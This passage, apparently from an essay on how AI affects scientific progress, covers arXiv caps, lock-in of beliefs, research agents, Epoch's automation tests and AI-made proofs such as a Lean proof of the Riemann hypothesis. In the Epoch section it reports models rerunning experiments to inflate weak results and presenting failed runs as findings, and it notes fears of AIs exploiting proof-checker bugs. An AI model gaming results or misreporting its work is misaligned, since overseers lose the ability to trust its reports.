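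arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, as Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reported when announcing the server's response. Since 1 October 2026, each submitter may send in two papers a month and have three under consideration at once. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors were sending in many poor papers and that good ones could wait days or weeks as a result. October still set a record of 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October is a day longer than September, though, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%.

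Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap limits the scientific record to what volunteer moderators have time to review, when AI now lets people get from a question to a result in days. That's a fair complaint if many of the extra papers are good. Submissions doubled in two years, but nobody has shown that discoveries doubled too, or that they slowed. The episode does show that AI made papers easier to write and that ways of checking them didn't keep up.

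### Could a flood of papers slow science down?

In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI could slow scientific progress. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress by most measures held steady or slowed. For instance, researchers who compared Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s through the 1980s rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones, despite enormous growth in funding and staff. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that each of these measures has flaws. One index of "disruptive" papers, for example, doesn't count AlphaFold, the protein-structure program that led to a Nobel Prize.

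Their explanation is that scientists can read only so many papers a year. When the number published soars, they fall back on work that is already famous, and papers with unfamiliar ideas go unnoticed. Authors see this and stay close to established ideas. Universities reinforce the habit by counting papers when they hire and promote. If this is right, using AI to write papers faster would do little to speed up progress, because the bottleneck is how much scientists can read.

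They also worry about errors, and cite evidence that machine learning had already led to mistakes in more than 600 papers across 30 fields. That problem should shrink as AI gets better, and a reliable aligned system might catch more errors than it makes. The attention problem is different, because even sound papers take time to read. But if the bottleneck is that no human can read forty thousand papers a month, an AI that reads them all and picks out the strange one that matters would relieve it. The Bing result may be a small sign of this.

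A more philosophical worry is that good predictions can stop scientists from replacing a bad theory. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the planets' movements very well, because they corrected each discrepancy by adding another small circle to a planet's path. The Sun-centred theory predicted no better at first, and won out because it was simpler. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that machine-learned models will work like those extra circles, giving scientists accurate predictions and no reason to look for a better theory. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* calls this "hypernormal science". The equations of electromagnetism implied radio waves before anyone had detected them, whereas a model trained to predict the existing measurements might have done so perfectly and never led anyone to radio. The worry applies well to pattern-finding models,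 but less well to an AI that can state a theory and work out its consequences.

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett explain in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) why scientists might not notice any of this. People tend to mistake access to an explanation for understanding, so a researcher with an accurate AI model of a disease may think they understand it. Researchers may also think they are testing every reasonable hypothesis when they are testing only those that suit the tool. For example, a psychologist who uses language models in place of human volunteers can study only behaviour that the models imitate. And because an AI seems to have no point of view, people may overlook the assumptions built into it.

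Messeri and Crockett compare the result to growing a single crop, which is efficient but leaves the whole harvest vulnerable to one disease. Scientists could likewise come to favour the questions and methods that suit AI, and to treat the AI's standpoint as a substitute for those of many different people. Messeri and Crockett argue from cognitive science and philosophy, and they didn't measure how often working scientists fall for these illusions. But if they are right, scientists in a narrowing field would say in surveys that it was broader than ever.

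### When everyone consults the same source

Scientists who study many different questions might still come to share mistaken beliefs if they all check those beliefs with one AI. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way this could happen. Language models learn people's opinions from their writing. People then ask the models questions, take the answers as independent confirmation of their opinions, and write with more confidence. The next models learn from that writing.

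In their mathematical version, a group of people and one AI are all trying to estimate the same number, such as the strength of a drug's effect. Everyone takes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement at each step. The people report their current beliefs to the AI, which combines them and announces the result, and they update on that. How much weight each party gives its own belief depends on how much evidence it thinks it has:

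AI's weight = its own evidence + λ₁ × (sum of the users' weights)

A user's weight = their own evidence + λ₂ × (AI's weight)

Here λ₁ is the AI's trust in each user and λ₂ is each user's trust in the AI. A value of 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. The mistake is that the AI's announcement already contains the user's own earlier opinion, so the user counts the same evidence twice. If there are *N* − 1 users, each trip from the users to the AI and back multiplies the weight of an old opinion by

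(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this number is 0.9, the echo fades and the group eventually finds the right answer, but if it is 1.1, the echo grows by 10% with every trip. New measurements arrive only at a steady rate, so early errors soon outweigh anything that people measure later. With a hundred users, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough to make the echo grow. This happens even though nobody in the model lies and the AI does what its users want, which is to pool what they know.

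The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because it counts any value except exactly the right one as false. The proof sets no minimum on the size of the error. A hundred people's early measurements may average out to something quite accurate, and the group would then get stuck on an answer that is nearly right. The double counting would also stop if the AI kept track of evidence it had already used, which an aligned system might well do. Qiu and colleagues say that fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from people work against lock-in.

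They also ran simulations in which a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played a hundred people and the authority those people consulted. The simulated people started with varied opinions, taken from an online debating forum, on four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations. Over repeated rounds their opinions converged, usually near one extreme. This is weak evidence about humans, because every participant was a copy of the same model with instructions about how far to trust the authority, and none of them could observe the world.

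To study real behaviour, they used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. They sorted the ideas in users' messages into a tree of related concepts, and scored the messages as diverse if two concepts picked at random tended to be on distant branches. They mostly used concepts about morality, politics or religion. Over the year, diversity fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of the older GPT-3.5. But the trend turned downward all three times the site switched to a newer version of a model, as the hypothesis predicts.

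But the site could have changed in other ways on those dates, and a new version may attract different questions because it is good at different things, even if nobody has changed their mind. Qiu and colleagues therefore followed the most active 1% of users through the switches. All six of their measures fell, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the main one wasn't (p = 0.07). They call the evidence preliminary and don't know why the drops happen. The data also don't cover scientific beliefs. In science, an experiment can contradict what everyone expects, which is a protection that people arguing about politics often lack.

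### Wider searches, and what would make a narrow one last

AI can also widen a search. Shin and colleagues found that professional Go players tried more new moves after superhuman programs appeared, and that their new moves got better. Hao and colleagues would like AI that helps people gather new kinds of data, and don't recommend that scientists use less of it. University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* also reports their point that a model that estimates what is probable is well placed to identify what is surprising.

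Another remedy is for laboratories to use AI systems with different training and habits, so that their errors would be less likely to coincide. Qiu and colleagues doubt that personalized AI would help, because it would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones, but their own formula gives more reason for hope. One user and one AI get stuck only if λ₁ × λ₂ exceeds 1, so at least one of them must trust the other more than itself. People may well trust a superhuman AI that much, but the AI would also have to defer heavily to them. Even if every pair got stuck, they would get stuck on different answers, and scientists could see that they disagreed.

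Narrowing also tends to correct itself. As more people crowd into a topic, the easy results run out, and scientists have more to gain by working on something else. Narrowing would become a stall only if something cancelled that advantage, and peer review could. If authors and referees both rely on the same AI, a paper that is unusual by the AI's standards may get poor reviews at every journal, and its author will learn not to write another like it. Qiu and colleagues raise this possibility but have no evidence that it is happening. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that editors who can no longer judge a paper by its writing may rely on the author's reputation instead, which would also hurt newcomers with odd ideas.

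Neglected topics lose researchers as well as papers. Once the last specialists retire, new students have nobody to learn from, and returning to the subject gets harder each year. Meanwhile, total knowledge could keep growing quickly through work in the crowded fields. If AI systems later explored the neglected topics by themselves, knowledge of those topics would grow too, but human inquiry into them would not have recovered.

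A lasting stall would also have to reach nearly everyone, because a single country, company or donor could fund research that others neglected. If that research produced a working drug or machine, it would be hard to dismiss, even if an AI referee rejected the theory behind it. This protection is weaker in fields such as cosmology, where a new idea may have no practical use for centuries, leaving other scientists' judgment as its only test.

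## AI systems that run whole research projects

If people stopped doing research, total knowledge could keep growing only if machines carried on without them. Several groups have built *research agents*, which are language models connected to software that lets them search the literature, run code and act on the results. Whether these agents could carry on alone depends on how much of the work people still have to do.

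### From an idea to a reviewed paper

The Tokyo company Sakana AI and its university partners built The AI Scientist to cover the whole research process. They confined it to machine learning, where a computer can run every experiment. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system works.

The system first proposes research ideas in a field the user names. For each idea, it writes a title, a reason for pursuing it and a plan for testing it. It then searches a database of papers and discards ideas that are too close to published work.

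Next it writes code for an experiment and runs it. If the code crashes, or a second AI model flags the resulting graphs as misleading, the system marks that version as faulty. It keeps many versions in a branching tree and picks several at a time to repair or improve. The work goes through four stages: getting a simple version to run, tuning its settings, carrying out the main experiments, and removing parts one by one to find out which matter. After each stage, a language model picks the most promising version, and the next stage builds on it. The system also repeats experiments with different random numbers to measure how much results vary by chance.

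It then writes a paper from its notes, looks for work to cite and checks the figures against their captions. An automated reviewer writes five separate reviews and combines them into a decision. On conference papers from 2025, which its model couldn't have seen in training, this reviewer was 66% accurate, with accepted and rejected papers weighted equally. Human reviewers got the same score in an earlier experiment at another conference, but the automated reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for the humans. A laboratory without people would let a lot of weak work through if it relied on such a reviewer.

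Yamada and colleagues also tested three of the system's papers on human referees by submitting them to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The organizers agreed, and told reviewers that some submissions came from an AI but not which ones. Only one of the three scored high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it, as planned from the start. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and the team thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32%. People had also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, but changed nothing in the papers.

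Google's Co-Scientist covers less of the research process, but researchers have tested some of its ideas in the laboratory. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2025) describes a team of AI agents that work on a goal written in ordinary language. One agent proposes hypotheses, another criticizes them, and a third compares them in debates and ranks them with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Another agent improves the hypotheses, and the ranking continues. The ratings rose the longer the system ran, but the system assigns them itself, so the later laboratory experiments are better evidence of the hypotheses' quality.

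Some of these experiments tested existing drugs against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Cancer specialists chose five drugs from the system's top thirty, and three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish. For a harder test, Gottweis and colleagues asked for drugs with no earlier evidence against this cancer. Experts picked three, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. It halved the growth of one line of leukaemia cells at 10 nanomolar, and needed 180 nanomolar to do the same to non-cancerous cells. But two other leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose that halved their growth would have slowed the non-cancerous cells even more. Co-Scientist also proposed three targets for treating liver scarring, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue.

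In another test, researchers asked Co-Scientist how certain pieces of DNA that can carry antibiotic resistance spread among many species of bacteria. They had already found, but not published, that the DNA reaches new hosts with the help of tails from different viruses that infect bacteria. Within two days, Co-Scientist ranked the same explanation first. The match is impressive, but the researchers already knew that the question had a good answer, and finding such a question is a large part of research.

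### What agents could do by late 2026

The models behind both systems are now well out of date. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 50 unpublished calculations from across theoretical physics. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less, and a physicist from a neighbouring specialty considerably longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right without hints, at an average cost of under $3 each. Several more of its answers at first appeared wrong, but the experts rechecked and found the errors in their own solutions.

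Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, because a physicist can solve them by adapting known methods. Before reaching such a calculation, someone has to build a theory and ask a good question about it. Chandra and colleagues say that, in their experience, agents that suggest new problems dwell on details that physicists find uninteresting. The agents also aren't good at replacing a problem that proves too hard with an easier one that is just as interesting. Chandra and colleagues haven't measured either weakness, and they acknowledge that other researchers' experiences may differ. Their October 2026 statement that agents had made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics may already be out of date. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that in November Anthropic's new model solved two open problems in the field.

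The same success closes off a way into research. Supervisors used to give problems like these to beginners, who learned the methods and sometimes got an original result. A student can still work through one for practice, but an agent can now produce the result for a few dollars.

Agents have done worse when they had to find the idea themselves. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked two models to invent a better way of training language models. Each had 3,000 hours on a GPU, the kind of chip that AI runs on. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares their results with a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the published technique's improvement, after an adjustment for its slower training, and seems to have done it by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved none. Newer models that had probably read the paper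 introducing the technique in training still didn't fully match its improvement, so the lack of a good idea wasn't the only obstacle.

Both models also exaggerated their results. They reran nearly identical experiments so that luck would make a useless method look better. Their written reasoning shows that they recognized the problem. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions that happened to score well. People then had to check everything. An aligned AI wouldn't mislead its users like this, so it would need less human checking, but alignment wouldn't supply the missing idea.

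Epoch has also tried to automate its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models met 65% of the criteria for acceptable work. A person still has to fix any result that scores below 100%. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of answers that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as a key finding.

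The following month, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. In the October round, models had done better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended tasks that call for judgment. By then Epoch had partly automated one task, making basic charts.

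### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Bigger models may not be enough to fix these weaknesses. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that the problem in the natural sciences comes from how developers train the models. Language models learn from published papers, which leave out a lot of what scientists know, including *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people learn by practice and from one another and never fully write down.

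One example is the search for solid electrolytes, materials that could replace the liquid inside batteries. Chemists who work on them know which published recipes tend to leave impurities, which impressive measurements are really due to the shape of the sample, and which materials several laboratories have tried and quietly abandoned. A model could read every paper on the subject without learning any of this.

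Journals also publish few failed experiments. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a program that had learned from unpublished failed attempts beat experienced chemists at predicting how to make new compounds. They use the study to show how much the literature omits. But it also supports the other side, because the program could learn from the failures once someone had recorded them.

They also worry that training models to give answers people like pulls the models toward accepted ideas. When Bisht and colleagues asked twelve leading models from four providers for hypotheses, the answers were similar. This weakens the hope that laboratories could avoid shared errors by using different AI systems. They also cite Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 saw a pattern in a crystal that the theory of the time ruled out, and later won a Nobel Prize for it. They suggest that a model trained on the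 literature would probably have dismissed the observation. That may be true, but many human scientists also dismissed it for several years.

People usually reply that AI keeps improving. Yamada and colleagues' automated reviewer rated papers by newer models more highly. Owen and Bye call recent progress "exceptionally fast" despite the poor results they report. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Fable 5 to make a program run faster needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with an older model.

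This is a good reason to expect that many of today's failures won't last. But it doesn't fully answer Bisht and colleagues, because even a much better model can't read knowledge that nobody wrote down. Machines would have to gather that knowledge themselves, perhaps by running robotic laboratories, failing often and keeping a record. Bisht and colleagues don't rule this out, but they argue that it needs new designs, such as a lasting record of an agent's beliefs that experiments can change. They also exempt mathematics from their argument, since software can check a proof in seconds.

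Checking results takes longer in other fields. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect new hypotheses to become almost free while physical tests stay expensive, so fields in which a computer can check the answer may advance faster. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 helped design 322 proteins that a laboratory then tested, and 35 of them attached to their targets (Linford, 2026, *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*). A new drug takes much longer to test because it has to go through human trials. The cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years, even as computational methods have improved.

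These limits would slow automated science, but they slow human science too. They also don't mean that AI needs human *researchers*. A nurse who gives patients a trial drug, or a technician who loads samples for a machine, does necessary work without choosing the research questions.

### Control without understanding

If machines do overcome these problems, people may gain new methods of controlling nature without knowing why the methods work. In "After science", a 2025 article in *Science*, James Evans and Eamon Duede argue that AI could extend human control over nature faster than human understanding of it. Co-Scientist's work on leukaemia is a small example. Most of the drug combinations it suggested worked better on one cell line than the separate drugs did, but their effects on another were mixed. Gottweis and colleagues say it will take further study to find out why.

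Anaesthesia was an earlier case of this, but researchers could study how it worked while doctors went on using it. If machines produce results much faster than people can study them, the backlog of unstudied results will grow, even if every result comes with an honest explanation. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that an AI proof about Yang–Mills theory, which is part of the mathematics behind particle physics, is 1,147 pages long in its written form.

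In 2009 the philosopher Paul Humphreys distinguished two scenarios for science done with machines. In the *hybrid scenario*, people and machines share the work, so the methods still have to suit human minds. In the *automated scenario*, the extreme case, machines do everything, so they could use theories that no person can follow.

Emanuele Ratti, also a philosopher, objected in 2020 that machine learning can't fully automate science, at least in biology. Someone has to decide which data to trust, how to label them and whether a result makes biological sense. Ratti argues that explicit rules can't settle these choices and that they require practical wisdom, which Aristotle called *phronesis*. The objection has weakened because language models now do many things that nobody knows how to reduce to rules. One can still object that machines make such choices badly. Epoch's results support that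 claim for now, but a better model could refute it.

### If the researchers leave

What a decline in human research would do to total knowledge depends on how much AI still needs researchers. Suppose that people must do a share *s* of the work in every project, and that AI does the rest almost instantly. If a fraction *r* of today's researchers remain and put all their time into that share, then

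Speed of science compared with before AI = r / s

If people must do a tenth of the work and nobody leaves, science goes ten times as fast as before. If half of them leave, it goes five times as fast, and if 95% leave, it goes half as fast. As long as AI needs researchers, losing them slows science, but total knowledge nearly stops growing only if almost all of them leave. Long before that, the remaining researchers would be extremely valuable, and governments and companies would have good reason to train more. An aligned AI could warn of the shortage and help teach. But training takes years, and new researchers might need tacit knowledge that was lost when the others left.

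If *s* falls to zero, total knowledge no longer depends on human researchers. Human inquiry could end while AI systems kept producing new cures and theories, and human understanding would stall too unless people kept studying what the machines found. In Bostrom's terms, that could be a flawed realization but not permanent stagnation.

Different fields may reach that point decades apart, and some may never reach it. Total knowledge is most at risk in fields where people wrongly expect AI to replace researchers. Students would avoid a career that seemed to have no future, much as Kulveit and colleagues predict for skills in general, and the field would lose its researchers while it still needed them.

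## Mathematics after the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics has come closer than any other science to running without human researchers. It needs no patients or laboratories, and software can check a proof that no person has read. In 2026 AI systems settled problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, including the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians are therefore among the first scientists to see machines produce major results faster than people can understand them.

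### The results of 2026

In May an OpenAI model disproved the eighty-year-old unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used the model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra (Smithsonian Magazine, *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*). In September OpenAI settled a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for a moving fluid can break down. In October it released 377 more results at once, most of them from a single prompt, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

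Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, used Claude and Wikipedia's page of unsolved problems to count how many famous problems were solved each year. From 2015 to 2025, about three were solved per year, none with AI. In 2026, thirteen were solved, all with AI. The count is rough, since three of the thirteen weren't on Wikipedia's page yet and one is a candidate theory in physics rather than a theorem, but the increase is too large to depend on a few doubtful cases.

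The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about prime numbers, those with no factors except one and themselves. Primes get rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula, Li(x), estimates how many there are up to any number *x*. If P(x) is the true count, the hypothesis implies that for all but small values of *x*

|P(x) − Li(x)| < √x × ln(x) / 8π

There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and this guarantees that the estimate misses by no more than 1.1 million.

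On 20 November, after months of work with Claude, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and of a broader statement, the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Alpöge published no readable version because it would have run to more than 250,000 pages.

### How a program can certify a proof nobody has read

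A proof in Lean includes every step, even those a textbook would skip. A small program, the *kernel*, checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. The kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow, whether it came from a careful person or from an AI that was guessing.

Such a check can still mislead. If someone slipped in an odd definition of a prime number, the kernel might correctly accept a theorem that was called the Riemann hypothesis but stated something else. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers ruled this out. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis whose wording experts had vetted. The volunteers put that statement in its own file, and two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

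The kernel could also have a bug, though few proofs written by people have been checked as thoroughly as the Riemann proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models found a spate of bugs in Lean's kernel and similar programs in 2026. Some people began to worry that an AI might exploit one instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner hadn't seen an AI do so unless someone had asked it to. He wrote a checker that comes with a proof, relative to set theory, that it can't accept a false proof. That checker accepted the Riemann proof within a day, as did the kernel and several programs by other people. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

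Such a check establishes only that one exact statement follows from the axioms. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang et al., 2026) points out that it can't show that the statement means what people intended, or that the result is new or important. It also doesn't verify any paper that comes with the code. Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't correspond to its written proof, so anyone who studied the written proof would learn a different argument from the one the computer checked.

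### Why nobody can yet explain the theorem

*After the heroes* (McBurnett 2026) quotes the number theorist Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

A proof's length doesn't by itself keep mathematicians from understanding why a theorem is true. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in eleven days to prove a theorem that Andrew Wiles had already proved in the 1990s. Nobody has to read those lines, because mathematicians can study Wiles's argument instead. The Riemann hypothesis has a machine-checked proof but no readable one yet.

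An AI also found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, but mathematicians could follow it almost immediately. The conjecture is about rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication, such as (x, y) → (x + y², y). Another rule of this kind, (x, y) → (x − y², y), undoes this one. The conjecture held that such an undoing rule always exists if the original rule's Jacobian determinant, a quantity from calculus that measures how the rule stretches space near each point, is the same nonzero number everywhere. A single rule that meets this condition but sends two different inputs to the same output is enough to refute the conjecture, because no rule can recover both inputs from that one output. A student can check by hand that the counterexample does both.

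It is harder to see where the example came from. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, soon posted an explanation on his blog. *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026) reports that tens of follow-up papers appeared within a week, many of them written with AI. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis can't be as compact as a single counterexample, which is enough to refute a general claim, because the proof has to give a reason that covers infinitely many cases.

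AI proofs can also be readable. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Tao (2026) listed three new results in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, from most to least digested. The first was a readable proof by Alpöge and two colleagues that the equations for a fluid without friction can break down. The second was a proof by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster for a fluid with friction, which had a clear strategy but still needed proper writing up. The third was the Riemann proof. All three relied heavily on AI, so they differed in how much work people had done to explain them.

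That work began on the Riemann proof at once. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic, with Claude's help, released a version of 300,000 lines and a compact one of 76,000. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide written with Claude and two other AI systems. It shows how the hypothesis follows from thirteen statements in more familiar terms, but it doesn't prove any of them, so a reader can follow the end of the argument but must trust the computer for the rest. McBurnett reports that the company Axiom took ten days to extend the method to whole families of other number systems, in a result that depends on three published theorems being right. Evidently, people can build on a proof with AI's help before anyone can explain it.

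### Tao's five stages

Tao (2026) had warned in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an August essay based on a July lecture, that mathematicians might soon have a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain. He starts with the simple goal of solving as many open problems as possible, and asks how people could meet it and still fail.

They could produce wrong proofs, so someone has to verify them. A correct proof may be unreadable, so someone has to write an exposition. Even a readable proof contributes little until other mathematicians have digested it and put its ideas into their own work. Finally, the most important results go into textbooks, with the right proof in place of the first one and with their links to neighbouring results made clear. Tao calls this last stage *canonicalization* and considers it the most valuable. Two of this year's results had got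 this far by the end of November:

| Stage | Jacobian counterexample | Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| Proof generation | July 2026 | November 2026 |
| Verification | By hand | By several independent programs |
| Exposition | Tao's explanation | Partial guides |
| Digestion and acceptance | Follow-up papers within a week | Barely begun |
| Canonicalization | Not yet | Not yet |

These stages used to go together. Nobody could prove a hard theorem without understanding a lot of mathematics, so mathematicians could award jobs and prizes for proofs and trust that understanding would follow. Tao invokes Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target. AI makes proofs, the target in this case, easy to produce. On one set of ten unpublished research problems, the AI systems available in May produced acceptable solutions to seven, for tens to hundreds of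 dollars each. The number of experts willing to read the solutions hasn't grown to match.

Tao therefore wants mathematicians to get less credit for being first and more for explaining, refereeing and organizing. He thinks mathematicians shouldn't publish a result if they can't give a clear, expert-level talk about it, and he would call a proof that nobody can explain incomplete even after a computer has verified it. By that rule, the Riemann proof is still incomplete. He also warns against explanations that are too smooth. When a human author struggles with a passage, the awkward writing shows readers where the difficulty lies, which helps them pick up some of the field's tacit knowledge. An AI that polishes everything equally removes those signs.

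Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, similarly wants a "motivated explanation" to earn academic credit comparable to what new proofs have earned. In September, however, a post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) described people moving in the other direction, using Lean as a time-stamp to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form that others could follow. Weinreich doubts that prestige can be shifted by decree, since checking large numbers of machine-made papers sounds boring, and expects companies to offer to automate the checking too.

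Mathematicians had already agreed on some rules in the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which grew out of a workshop in the Netherlands and was published in June 2026. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. The declaration makes 23 recommendations, including that mathematicians disclose the tools they use, try to credit earlier work, and supply formal proofs where feasible. It allows the use of AI but reserves credit and responsibility for people, on the grounds that AI "may obscure, but does not replace, the collective human labor behind a result". Responsibility is harder to honour than credit, because a person who checks that a proof compiles and puts their name to it can't answer questions about it if they don't understand it.

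### Does an unintelligible proof miss the point?

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think it does. In *After Math* (2026), they distinguish two notions of proof. A *logical* proof is a chain of deductions that a machine can check. An *intelligible* proof contains ideas that people can grasp, pass on and use again. A genuine proof is both. In the past, logical proofs were usually intelligible too, because nobody could construct an enormous logical proof without having the ideas first, but now AI can. They conclude that OpenAI gave mathematicians an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem but not clearly a solution, and compare this to the computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* giving 42 as the meaning of life.

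They see value in formal proof, because Lean provides certainty and an inspiring argument with gaps can delay a field for years. But they reject the advice that mathematicians should simply keep doing mathematics, as chess players kept playing after computers beat them. Chess players aim to win, whereas mathematicians want concepts, theories and new questions as well as answers, so work remains after a machine has answered the old questions.

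De Toffoli and Duede add in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof is special because a reader can, in principle, check it without trusting anyone. This is less damaging to the Riemann proof than it sounds, because dozens of people ran the code themselves and anyone with enough computing power can do the same. They still have to trust their software, but they don't have to trust Alpöge.

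Philosophers had a version of this argument after 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the Four Colour Theorem using a computer to check more cases than any person could. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, revisits that debate and draws on the philosopher Yehuda Rav's 1999 argument that the methods and connections inside a proof are worth far more than the theorem it proves. Appel and Haken devised their strategy themselves and left the cases to the computer, whereas mathematicians are having to recover the strategy of the Riemann proof from its code.

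On the other side, Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". All of them became unconditional on the same day, without anyone needing to understand the proof. Sutherland, who compiled the code independently, called the proof "a human triumph, and a day for celebration" in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). He credits the people who built Lean and the language models, and the mathematicians of past millennia.

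Both sides can be right, since Yates describes a gain in total knowledge while De Toffoli and Duede ask about human understanding. An answer without an explanation is also more useful when it is surprising. Pagel notes that almost nobody doubted the Riemann hypothesis, which computers had confirmed in its first 12 trillion cases, so people mostly wanted a proof for its ideas. The Jacobian and unit distance results contradicted what most mathematicians believed, so even without an explanation, people would have known to stop trying to prove the conjectures.

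A bare answer might also do harm. On 3 September, five days before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, Tao (2026) warned that an AI solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Engineers already simulate fluids well, so the answer would change little in practice. Mathematicians valued the problem largely for what they might invent while working on it, and fewer will now try to solve it.

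It is an open question whether AI proofs will stay hard to read. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), Li, Zhou and colleagues had three models prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements* and compared each proof's citations with those in the standard English edition. They scored each pair of proofs by dividing the number of citations the two shared by the number that appeared in either. Proofs from repeated runs of one model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged about 0.68 with each other but only 0.37 with the human proofs. About 40% of the AI citations were to definitions and axioms, compared with 13% of the human ones.

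Much of that difference arises because the models had to list everything they used, while the human proofs leave obvious steps unstated. Opus followed the human author's line of argument, in more or less detail, in 68% of its proofs and took a different route in only 27%. The newer Fable 5.1 took a different route in 7% and GPT-6 Astra in 35%, so there's no sign here that proofs become steadily stranger as models improve. But Euclid's propositions are very different from modern number theory, and a machine proving something for the first time has no human proof to follow.

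### Careers, students and motivation

Mathematics is also an early test of the third route to a stall, loss of incentive. According to Weinreich, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman stopped taking graduate students because he didn't know how to guarantee them a research career. In July he won a Fields Medal, the field's most prestigious prize, and announced he was taking leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Weinreich expects universities to ask why they should employ professors if anyone can generate papers at will. Ordinary papers are at risk as well as famous problems. Before releasing a finished paper on matroids, a topic in combinatorics, Ronnie Cheng gave the project to an AI system called Danus, which produced an equivalent proof.

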